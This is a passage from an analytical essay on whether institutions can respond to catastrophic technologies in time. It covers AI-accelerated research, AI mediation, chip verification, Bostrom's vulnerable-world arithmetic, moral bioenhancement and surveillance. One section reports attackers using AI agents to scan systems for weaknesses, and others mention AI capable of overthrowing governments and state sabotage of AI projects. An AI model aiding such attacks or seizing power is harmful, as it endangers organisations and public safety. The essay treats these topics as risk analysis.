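Todd's comparison covers the recent past, but the pace may be changing. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

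The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

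How much this shortens the window depends on whether the acceleration continues. If progress stays at twice the old pace, research that would have taken twenty years will take ten. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, from twice the old pace this year to four times next year, the first three years will contain 14 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the full twenty will take less than three and a half years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the acceleration will keep compounding for that long on a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. METR's measurement of Anthropic's current pace cannot settle that disagreement.

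### Spotting danger with AI

AI is speeding up technology, and it might speed up institutions too. The pessimist's argument assumes that institutions will keep moving at their old pace. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines find ways to make everyone involved better off. It identified four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding what others want and can do, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and creating institutions. A pandemic, for example, requires governments to divide the cost of preparation fairly, report outbreaks honestly, and keep their promises to share supplies when their own citizens are frightened. AI could help with each of these, but much more with some than with others.

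AI can already help people notice some dangers sooner. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks to answer a question, so a government using AI could now ask far more questions.

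But governments also need answers to conditional questions, such as how much banning an experiment would reduce the risk of a pandemic. Alexander lists these among the questions that AI forecasters have not yet shown they can answer well. Matching superforecasters is also less reassuring on questions about AI, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Even a good forecast is of little use if ministers ignore it.

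### Finding a deal

In the best-known experiment on using AI to reach agreement, published in 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The group then criticized the most promising statement, and the system revised it.

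*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and that the machine's statements reflected dissenting views as well as the majority's. That preference is a modest advantage in quality, but the advantage in speed is much larger because the system could work with thousands of groups at once.

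AI mediation could help negotiators, who do not need to share one another's deeper beliefs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as whatever the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, and suggests that a mediator could clarify their remaining disagreements so that they can vote or bargain over them. However, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, does not inform participants about the issue, so it would not help a government that wrongly thought a technology was safe. A statement that everyone accepts may also be too vague to be useful, like the UN text on autonomous weapons.

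The British volunteers also had little reason to lie, whereas governments often have one. In Fearon's example of two states, A will accept no less than 50 per cent of a territory and B will let A have up to 70. Suppose each confidentially tells an AI mediator its limit, and the mediator proposes the midpoint. If both are honest, A gets 60 per cent. If A claims to need at least 60, the midpoint rises to 65. B may likewise claim that it will let A have no more than 55. If both lie in this way, the mediator finds no overlap and reports that no deal is possible, even though both states would accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent. A faster mediator would let them try again sooner, but they would still have a reason to bluff.

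### Checking an agreement about AI

An agreement to limit AI is easier to check than one on biological weapons, because the most powerful AI systems require huge numbers of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a system in which governments would account for all large-scale use of these chips and show that it was for permitted activities. This would be less intrusive than tracking researchers or ideas.

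In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips that are already monitored, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding any existing chips that a country has hidden. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building as a last resort, and new chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips.

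Hidden chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. The search covered only large facilities and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but they might miss smaller ones.

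The number of chips needed to build a dangerous system may also fall as methods improve. Suppose it is 100,000 today and halves every year. It would drop below 10,000 in a little over three years, and satellites might then miss a facility large enough to break the agreement. Governments therefore face a second deadline, because an agreement they could verify now might be impossible to verify later. If they start tracking new chips soon, they will have fewer hidden ones to find.

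*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a stand-in for how dangerous the model is, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. A country could obey a limit on computing and still produce a dangerous model by using its chips more efficiently.

The United States turned against inspections for biological weapons partly because it worried that they would expose secrets. AI might ease that worry. An AI inspector could in principle read a laboratory's records, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and delete everything it had seen. But the governments involved would have to be sure nobody had tampered with it, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

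### Making promises believable

Inspections reveal cheating only after it starts, which may be too late to solve a commitment problem. AI chips could help solve this problem if manufacturers designed them to stop working unless an international body renewed their licences every few months. If a government expelled the inspectors, its licences would lapse and its chips would soon be useless. Even a rival that thought the government dishonest could then believe its promise, because breaking it would remove the advantage the government hoped to gain.

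This would not solve every commitment problem. Engineers working for a determined government might find a way to disable the lock, and millions of older chips don't have one. Whoever controlled the licences would have great power over everyone else, and countries would have to agree on who that should be. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such measures are technically feasible. They don't assess legal or commercial obstacles, or political ones like those that defeated the Baruch Plan.

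### When the same tools help people threaten and deceive

An AI that understands what another government fears can help find a deal that reassures that government or a threat that frightens it, and an AI that communicates well can also lie well. A country that can use a commitment device to bind itself to keep the peace can also use one to bind itself to attack unless its neighbour pays, which makes the threat much more believable. The technology for verifying treaties could also help a dictator watch dissidents.

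Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative and coercive abilities are closely related, but argue that gains in coercive ability may largely cancel out when both sides make them, while gains in cooperative ability add up. For example, if two negotiators both get better at bluffing and at spotting bluffs, neither gains much advantage over the other, but both benefit if they get better at finding deals.

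The reply is plausible for rivals of similar strength who get the new tools at about the same time. It does not hold for a government and its citizens, because a citizen can't cancel out mass surveillance by watching the government back. It also fails for surprise attack, because if two countries both get better at it, each is in more danger. Whether AI makes cooperation easier overall depends heavily on who gets which tools first. A few companies and the governments with power over them will probably be first.

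### The stages that stay slow

Even if AI tools for cooperation work well, they will speed up some stages much more than others. Suppose AI makes noticing the danger and agreeing on rules ten times faster. In the earlier example, those two stages would shrink from five years to six months. But building and enforcing would still take five years, so the whole response would take five and a half years instead of ten, which is still too slow for a four-year window.

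Human attention is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can summarize thousands of opinions in mediation, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Ministers and voters also need time to understand a proposal and decide whether to trust it. They could delegate more of this to AI, but they would give up some control over what they agree to.

Governments could save more time by building before they agree. They don't need a treaty to develop tamper-proof cameras, design chips with locks or train inspectors. If this cut the building stage from four years to one, and AI shortened the first two stages as before, the response would take two and a half years and fit within a four-year window. This is a strong argument against treating even short timelines as hopeless.

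The pessimist can answer that AI also shortens the time institutions have to respond. If AI cuts the time they need from ten years to five and a half, but the time they have from twenty years to five, they will respond too late when they would otherwise have been in time. So far, the evidence that AI speeds up research is much stronger than the evidence that it speeds up diplomacy. METR found a large effect inside a leading company, while the Habermas Machine has only helped volunteers agree on non-binding statements.

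### Buying time

The other approach is to give institutions more time to respond. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. If institutions need five and a half years to respond and the dangerous technology would arrive in five, even a one-year delay would be enough.

Protective technologies can also make agreement easier, as substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons did. Vaccines that work against many related viruses would reduce the harm that a treaty on biological weapons has to prevent. Better inspection methods would make it less risky to sign an agreement about AI, and a single country or charity can fund research on them without anyone else's permission.

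Slowing a technology is harder, and people who worry about AI disagree about when to try. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants developers to pause work on better AI algorithms until security and safety research have caught up. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Waiting could be fatal if the danger is as close as Christiano fears, but if it is further off, a pause now might end before governments have noticed the danger or begun to negotiate, and gain them little.

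A pause among rivals is an agreement, so it has the same problems of trust and verification as any other. Patel argues that if a global treaty on superintelligence will be necessary, Americans should stop antagonizing China now. A country that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. It is also hard to slow only the dangerous research, because an AI that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus, and the same laboratories use the same chips to build both the AI that helps diplomats and the AI those diplomats want to limit.

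Even a successful limit on chips would become harder to maintain, because researchers would keep finding ways to build powerful systems with fewer chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller facilities. They might need to watch only a few states and giant companies at first, but later thousands of smaller organizations, any one of which could cause a disaster.

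## When a few dangerous people are enough, and whether motives can be changed

Penalties deter people who care what happens to them. New York's diplomats mostly stopped parking illegally once they could lose their plates for it, and free riders contributed once other players could fine them. But Bostrom argues that even the certainty of being caught would not deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them. If a technology lets individuals do enormous damage, safety depends on how many people can use it, how many of them want to do that damage, and how often their attempts succeed.

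### A world with easy nuclear bombs

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, an imagined history of home-made nuclear bombs, starts from a real event. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, he also realizes that anyone could make a bomb from household materials.

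Szilard wants to keep this secret, but other physicists will soon have the same idea. Few will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The government closes university departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs try to guess why. Some guess correctly, and a few of those tell colleagues to impress them. Even if no American talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

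Governments could then try to remove the ingredients by banning glass and seizing batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, whether out of nihilism, for extortion, or just to see what would happen. In the better outcome, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity, under strict surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

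A few hundred of these bombers could destroy civilization by each destroying a city, even if they never worked together. Bostrom compares this with a world in which a small bomb takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive that, though a well-funded terrorist group would become more dangerous. But if five such people could release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

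### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose N people are able to cause a disaster, and each has the same small chance, p, of doing so over some period, such as a decade. The chance that a particular person does not act is 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that none of them acts is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

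Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The table shows the results for one person in a million and one in two million.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts, if p is 1 in 1 million | The same, if p is 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

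When only a few people are able to carry out an attack, halving the fraction who would do so roughly halves the risk of at least one attack. But if ten million people are able to and one in a million would, halving that fraction hardly changes the risk, because we would still expect five attackers instead of ten.

The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. Suppose 100 scientists know a dangerous fact, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 87 per cent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Making the scientists kinder would not help, because they already want to do the right thing.

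The formula leaves out three things. People do not decide independently, and Bostrom expects the first attack to give others the idea. People with a rare ability are not a random sample of humanity, since most have trained for years and employers have often checked their backgrounds. Many attempts also fail, and if one in ten succeeds, the risk from a million capable people falls from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

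### Why halving the residual may help so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests that if a new technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, the number that person could kill may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people.

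| Deaths that one attacker can cause | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Suppose 1,000 people would carry out such an attack. That is enough to cause a catastrophe in every row except the top one. If a government reduces their number to 500, that is still enough in the same four rows. The reduction prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000.

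Bostrom estimates how likely that is using tenfold steps. Going from 500 to 1,000 covers about 0.3 of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any of three steps, the chance that it falls between 500 and 1,000 is 0.3 divided by 3, or 10 per cent. With six steps, the chance is 5 per cent.

These are percentage points, so they are a small share of the risk only when the risk is already high. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million and only ten people would attack, the chance that ten are enough is about 17 per cent. With five attackers it is about 12 per cent, so halving the group removes nearly a third of the risk. Bostrom's estimate is reasonable if the residual is large, but too pessimistic if it is very small.

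### How many people want mass destruction

The figure of one in a million is an assumption. Bostrom's main evidence that such people exist is that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. This shows that there are some such people, but two groups are weak evidence of how many there are.

Past attacks also show how hard mass killing has been, even for organized groups. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. Its biological attacks killed nobody, and its deadliest attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed just over a dozen people. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, but it used hijacked aircraft rather than biological or chemical weapons.

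Skilled people sometimes turn to murder. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before he could be tried, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker came from a fairly small group of specialists, and the rate of murderers in that group was evidently much higher than one in a million.

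Airline pilots provide another rough check, because each of them could kill hundreds of people on almost any working day. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have blamed a few other crashes since 1990 on pilots who crashed deliberately. Airlines employ only a few hundred thousand pilots at a time, so the share who deliberately crash a plane at some point in their careers is probably above one in a million, even though employers screen them and colleagues sit beside them.

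However, a man who kills 149 other people along with himself does not necessarily want to kill a billion. Bostrom makes a similar point about computer hackers. They share many of the motives he expects in his imaginary bombers, but he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would carry out a malicious hack. If willingness keeps falling as the damage rises, the technologies that need only one attacker are also those the fewest people would use. Bostrom does not account for this when he calculates the effect of halving the residual.

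People who want to destroy everything may be bad at it, because despair or delusion may make it hard to work patiently for a year, or to recruit four helpers without one of them going to the police. One in a million is a believable rate for people who would kill hundreds, but nobody has good evidence about the rate for people who would kill billions and could manage it. If that rate is one in a billion, a billion people would need the means to kill billions before the chance that at least one of them would do it reached 63 per cent.

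### Whether repression makes more enemies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays too little attention to what turns people into members of the residual. Ćirković blames totalitarianism, and he names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later has the chance, she invites aliens to invade Earth.

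Ćirković proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies create a significant part of the residual. Some people learn contempt for life from the ideology, while others lose all sympathy for humanity because of what they have suffered. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to catch a few dangerous people slowly becomes oppressive and creates more of them. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged, which he thinks would at least give us more time.

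The idea is plausible, but Ćirković supports it only with a novel and general works on totalitarianism, not with measurements. Repression is clearly not the only cause, since Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan and the Germanwings co-pilot grew up in democratic Germany. Under Bostrom's arithmetic, halving a large residual lowers the risk by 5 or 10 percentage points, so doubling it would raise the risk by about the same amount. Repression would have to multiply the number of dangerous people by ten to raise the risk by 17 to 33 points. A smaller increase would matter much more if the residual started out tiny.

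### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Computer crime is a real example of a harmful ability becoming cheaper and easier to use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Security companies have also tracked a rise, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

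The attackers use software that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the software was designed to help organizations test their own defences. Attackers combine it with cheap, openly available AI models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

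The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are easy to detect for now, though future versions may be stealthier. Even so, organizations in several sectors reported incidents, which suggests that many had neglected basic security.

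AI has apparently changed what attackers can do much more than what they want. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. In the formula, p stays about the same while N and the number of attempts grow.

The rise in attacks came quickly. On 22 September, an NCSC official warned in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that AI would favour attackers for the time being. Software makers had been repairing flaws at record rates since the summer. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, but two months later the NCSC was reporting one.

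Suppose defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts. With a million capable people and p at one in a million, the chance of at least one success falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if AI makes a hundred times as many people capable, the chance returns to 63 per cent. Stopping nearly all cyberattacks is good enough for a company, because it can usually recover from a successful one by restoring its files, but stopping nearly all attempts would not be enough against a disease that could kill billions. Vaccines also take much longer to reach people than software repairs take to reach computers.

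It may be possible to keep N small instead. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. New technologies often require special equipment and training for their first several years, and during that time laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by screening their staff. The United States has required such checks for work with dangerous microbes since the anthrax letters. But Bostrom points out that someone turned away in one country can look for a laxer one, and that the rules still focus on samples of microbes even though information is increasingly the greater worry.

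### Drugs for better motives

If too many people have the ability to do serious harm, the alternative to stopping them is to change what they want. Russell doubted that his imagined physiologists would inject the world's rulers with benevolence unless they were already benevolent themselves. He thought governments were more likely to use such injections on their subjects. Governments could make the children of the powerful inclined to command and the children of workers inclined to obey. The only difficulty he foresaw was keeping people submissive at home but ferocious towards foreign enemies, and he did not doubt that "official science" would manage it.

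Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, hope to improve people's motives. They define moral enhancement as strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, so that people try harder to do what they think is right for its own sake. Penalties do not count, because someone who behaves well only from fear has not become a better person. By this definition, the crackdown in New York did not morally enhance the diplomats. Changing motives is attractive because better people would behave well even when nobody was watching.

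They describe their proposal as cautious. They admit that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that it would also require moral education and better laws, and that it is too early to know whether any safe and effective method exists. They argue only that the danger justifies looking for one. They think biology can strengthen altruism partly because women are on average more altruistic than men. This is weak evidence, since upbringing could explain some of the difference. They also note that therapy and reasoning have failed to make psychopaths care more about others.

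Persson and Savulescu, like Bostrom, argue that as more people gain the power to kill on a vast scale, a few malevolent or deranged ones are enough to put everybody at risk. This is a problem for their remedy, because such people are the least likely to volunteer for treatment. Even a compulsory programme would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million is dangerous, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and a drug that cured 99 per cent of them would leave 80.

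### What the drugs have done so far

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that the body releases during touch and sex and that people can also take as a nasal spray. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues asked volunteers how much money they would entrust to a stranger. Of those who had inhaled oxytocin, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of those who had inhaled a placebo. But each group had only 29 people. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with several hundred people in 2020 and found no overall effect on trust.

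If oxytocin does make people more sympathetic, it may do so only towards their own group. Persson and Savulescu report experiments in which people chose whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those who had taken oxytocin were significantly more likely to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. Persson and Savulescu call this result frustrating and conclude that moral reflection would have to accompany the drug. A drug that strengthened only group loyalty could worsen the hatred between groups that Russell feared.

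Drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, have had mixed effects too. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. The first change seems like a moral improvement, but people who reject unfair offers are giving up money to punish greed, and this kind of anger kept people contributing in the public goods experiments. A population that took such a drug might be gentler but easier for free riders to exploit.

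These experiments measured small decisions by ordinary volunteers over a few hours. They cannot show whether a drug would change anyone's character for years, or whether it would stop a person who wanted to commit mass murder.

### Freedom, delay and power

The bioethicist John Harris objected that moral bioenhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. In a passage Persson and Savulescu quote, he calls the space between knowing what is good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". They reply that if free will is compatible with our choices being determined by causes, someone a drug has made more responsive to moral reasons is as free as someone born that way. If it is not compatible, they argue, free choices have no complete cause, so no drug could fully control them.

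Persson and Savulescu had argued that drugs or implants to make people cleverer would be too dangerous without moral enhancement, because they would help a corrupt minority build better weapons. Harris also objected that, during the delay, people would die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton had warned of the danger of holding enhancement back in her own reply to Persson and Savulescu, *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010).

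Gordon and Ragonese take the complaint further in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective moral enhancement requires major scientific advances, so holding back cleverer scientists would delay moral enhancement too. Gordon and Ragonese would therefore give the first intelligence-enhancing drugs only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers succeeded, anyone else who wanted to become cleverer would have to accept moral enhancement first.

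This is a neat solution if drugs are the main way people become more capable. But the attackers the NCSC described became more capable by using software, and nobody could make them take a drug before they used it.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that changing people's feelings would make them more moral. A few drinks can make someone braver or more affectionate, but a brave person may fight for a bad cause. On many accounts of morality, acting well means responding to the right reasons, so a drug would have to make people feel love only for what deserved it. Someone worried about mass murder may not care whether a drug makes people more moral, as long as it prevents the murder.

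Sparrow's objection about power is more serious. He argues that the reply to Harris overlooks the power that those who give the treatment have over those who receive it. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A teacher has to offer reasons, which a pupil may dispute, whereas a drug works whether or not the person agrees. Sparrow adds that governments would probably find it much easier to make people docile than to make them moral, as Russell also feared.

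He concludes that only a country with strong democratic institutions and well-informed citizens who respected one another's rights could safely use moral bioenhancement, and that such a country would probably not need it. Evidence that rules can change behaviour quickly supports this view where most people respond to incentives. But if one murderer could kill millions, social justice alone might not be enough to keep such a country safe.

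### A few leaders or everyone

The case for changing motives is strongest when only a few people have the power to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the leaders of the nine nuclear states each have a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in the next decade. The chance that at least one does is about 17 per cent. Halving each leader's chance to 1 per cent nearly halves the whole risk, to about 9 per cent. Bostrom expects a much smaller reduction in risk from halving the apocalyptic residual. He agrees that more peaceful attitudes in even a few powerful states could help a great deal. He suggests that an advantage to striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

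But leaders would have good reason to refuse the treatment. In Fearon's example of two states disputing a territory worth 100, B can expect 30 from a war, so A can demand at most 70. If a drug made B's leader care so much about the dead that the war seemed twice as costly, B would expect only 20, and A could demand 80. War would become less likely, but B would get a worse deal. Each leader would therefore want the other to take the drug first, and would need proof that the other had taken it. Russell's physiologists avoided this problem by injecting every ruler on the same day. A ruler made gentler by the drug might also lose power to a more ruthless rival at home.

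Changing everyone's motives would help most when millions of people each do a little harm, as with climate change. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people to cause the catastrophe. If people became so altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would prevent the catastrophe only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

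He does allow for a larger indirect benefit. If many people became slightly more benevolent, they might support stronger institutions, which could restrain those who had not changed. This is probably the best argument for Persson and Savulescu's proposal, because it does not require the drug to reach every dangerous person. It also addresses their worry that voters with narrow sympathies will reject institutions those voters need.

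But changing motives this way would take a long time. Persson and Savulescu say that it may be decades before anyone discovers an effective method, and they expect it to work best on children. If doctors began treating five-year-olds in 2040, the first of them would reach voting age in most countries in 2053 and turn fifty, a typical age for a national leader, in 2085.

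## What coercive security requires and where it fails

Changing people's motives with drugs would take decades even if it worked, so a pessimist who expects danger sooner will want somebody to stop dangerous people by force. Writers have described three main ways to do this. Police could watch everyone, rival states could sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or many separate owners could run defences that also monitor one another.

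### Watching everyone

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time, including what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and people and AI watch for abuse by the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments might use such a system.

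He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of the current cost. He thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

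Recognizing preparations for an attack is much harder than filming them. Bostrom says the difficulty depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the AI would have to distinguish someone building a bomb from someone mending a torch.

Even a very accurate AI system would flag many innocent people as suspects. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is planning an attack. If the AI wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 82 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the AI could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

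The police would also have to catch nearly every attacker. If all 8,000 tried and any one of them could cause a global catastrophe, a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all would require the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. If only eight people tried, the police could miss about one in 800 for the same chance. The standard is much lower for a weapon that destroys a single city, since civilization could survive a few failures.

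One careless country could undo the work of all the others. Bostrom says that for a disease that could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls, even if its constitution protects privacy. Worldwide preventive policing therefore needs some form of global governance. Such policing also does little to restrain governments. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens, so better control at home might make wars worse.

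He mentions some less intrusive versions. In one, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. In another, the AI might send an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten found it suspicious. But the list would miss people nobody suspects, and random citizens are unlikely to recognize a dangerous virus.

### The arithmetic of endless vigilance

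Any system of vigilance has some chance of failing each year, and these chances accumulate. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the system has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century without failure.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making the guards ten times as reliable lets the system last about ten times as long, but it will still fail eventually if the yearly risk never falls further. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, illustrated this after Hanson suggested that a world government might one day destroy itself and everyone else. The reader assumed that the government's yearly chance of destroying itself was the same as a person's yearly chance of suicide, 13.42 in 100,000. At that rate, the government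 would have a 98.67 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26.1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

If the risk keeps falling fast enough, failure is no longer inevitable. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every twenty years. Each twenty-year period then adds half as much risk as the one before, and the chance of never failing is about 75 per cent.

Keeping surveillance at the same level indefinitely will not achieve this. If the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubles every five years, the police must halve the share of attempts they miss over the same period to keep the risk constant. Something also has to make the attacks less dangerous. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close once people have an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a society needs to keep watch for only twenty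 years, until it has a vaccine or some other defence, it has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok proposes speeding up technology in general to shorten the period between the arrival of a dangerous technology and its antidote. If the antidote would normally arrive twenty years after the danger, doubling the pace of progress would cut the gap to ten. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year of the gap, the total chance would fall from 18 to 10 per cent. But the danger would also arrive sooner, giving institutions half as long to prepare, and the approach only works if every dangerous technology has an antidote, as Tabarrok assumes.

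### Sabotage between rival states

Nuclear powers can threaten one another, even though no police force can arrest them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using such threats to prevent a race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

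Under MAIM, the great powers watch each other's AI projects. If one seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals sabotage the project, secretly at first and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each government expects this, so none tries to build such an AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

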